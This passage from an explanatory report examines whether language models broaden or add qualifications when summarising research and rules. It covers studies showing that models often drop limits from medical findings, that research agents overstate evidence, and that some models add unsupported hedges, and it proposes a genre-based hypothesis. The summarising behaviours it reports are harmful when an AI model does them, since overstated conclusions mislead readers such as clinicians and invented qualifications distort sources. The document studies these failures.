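The main contrary evidence comes from summaries of scientific research, in which models often remove limits instead of adding them. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (*Royal Society Open Science*), Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

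The researchers looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader: dropping a quantity or a restriction to the people studied, turning a past result into a present-tense statement, and turning a finding into a recommendation. One original text reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The model's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, and left out the doses, the period and the comparison.

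Overall, the odds that a summary of an abstract contained a broad conclusion were twice those for the abstract itself. The newer models' results for 100 medical abstracts show how much the models differed:

| | Broadened, simple prompt | Narrowed, simple prompt | Broadened, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 2% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 3% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 3% | 67% |
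| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | 5% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | 2% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 3% | 8% |

With the simple prompt, every model in the table broadened conclusions far more often than it narrowed them. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries by medical experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% interval 3.1 to 7.7).

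The accuracy prompt, which told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the study compared with the simple prompt, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Setting the models to give their most predictable output lowered those odds by 76% compared with a more random setting. Liao and colleagues found that a request for accuracy led newer models to add qualifications, so similar requests have made some summaries broader than the source and others more qualified.

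Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters prefer confident, widely applicable answers, which teaches models to leave out limits. They did not test this, and it conflicts with the idea that training teaches models to be cautious. A reward-based explanation can account for both results only if raters want different things in different tasks. It would need to specify in advance when raters reward confidence and when they reward qualifications.

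The study is strong evidence that models do not add qualifications to every kind of text. It is weaker evidence about how often they invent conditions. The researchers counted a summary as narrower only if it changed the scope, tense or type of a conclusion in one of the listed ways, so they could have missed invented conditions. They also did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and a change from past to present tense is often harmless.

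### Newer models err in different directions

Models still often drop qualifiers in 2026. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that read many sources and write a report. A judge model compared each main conclusion with evidence from the cited documents and scored it from 1 (faithful) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant that the conclusion was materially stronger or broader than the evidence. At least 22% of conclusions scored 3 or more for every system on every set of questions. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%.

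Three models appear in both this study and the one on defensive writing:

| | Unsupported qualifications per 100 words in rewritten results paragraphs | Conclusions materially stronger than the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 25–27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.20 | 46–60% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.08 | 45–54% |

GPT-5.6 Sol added the most qualifications and overstated the evidence least often. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off, because it comes from three models and two different tasks. The pattern was also different in early 2025, when Claude models stayed closer to the original conclusions than ChatGPT-4o did. The direction of error may therefore depend on how the developer trained each model.

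*FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark on materials research, found a similar split. Some of its questions have several correct options, and the model must choose only the outcomes that a study reported. Four of the five general-purpose models chose all the correct options plus at least one unsupported option on 35% to 49% of these questions. GPT-6 Astra did so on 19% but left out correct options on 30%.

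GPT-6 Astra accepted fewer unsupported findings than the other models but added more unsupported qualifications to science paragraphs. When summarising regulations, a cautious model could similarly invent fewer steps but add more exceptions and hedges. Counting all additions together would not show this difference.

### A hypothesis about genre

One hypothesis could explain both omissions and additions. Models may make a text more typical of its genre. Science summaries would then lose qualifiers because short accounts of research often state findings broadly, and rules without conditions would gain them because regulations often have conditions.

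A simple formula makes the idea testable. If a rule has $q$ conditions, the typical rule in its genre has $\bar{q}$, and $w$ is the strength of the pull from 0 to 1, then the expected number of conditions in the answer is

$$\hat{q} = (1-w)\,q + w\,\bar{q}$$

Suppose the typical regulation has two conditions and $w$ is 0.25. Answers about a rule with no conditions would contain 0.5 invented conditions on average, or one in every two answers. Answers about a rule with six conditions would contain five on average, so the model would omit one. The same tendency would make the model add conditions to simple rules and omit them from complicated ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured $w$ or the typical number of conditions.

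Two papers offer some indirect support. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) note in *Generics in science communication* that scientists often make statements about whole categories without giving quantities, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and that models frequently adopt this style. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) treats phrases such as "subject to" and "except where" as markers of exceptions in Greek legislation. This fits the idea that exceptions are familiar in legal writing, but it does not show how many a typical rule has.

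Other evidence counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, the same science paragraphs gained qualifications when the prompt mentioned peer review but not when it asked for polishing, so the source's genre cannot explain the difference. The models in Mohammadi's experiment dropped qualifiers from rule-like material, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts for law. Differences between models given the same task are also too large for genre alone to explain.

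A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the request determines the genre, so a paragraph written for reviewers usually takes a different form from a summary. That is reasonable, but the hypothesis would then fit almost any result unless researchers measured each genre's usual form beforehand.

To test this hypothesis properly, researchers would first count the conditions in large samples of regulations, official guidance and game rules. They would then write invented rules with zero, one, three and six conditions, present each rule as a regulation, as official guidance and as a game rule, and ask several models the same neutral question about it. They would count invented and missing conditions separately. The hypothesis predicts more additions than omissions when a rule has fewer conditions than is usual for its genre, and more omissions than additions when it has more.
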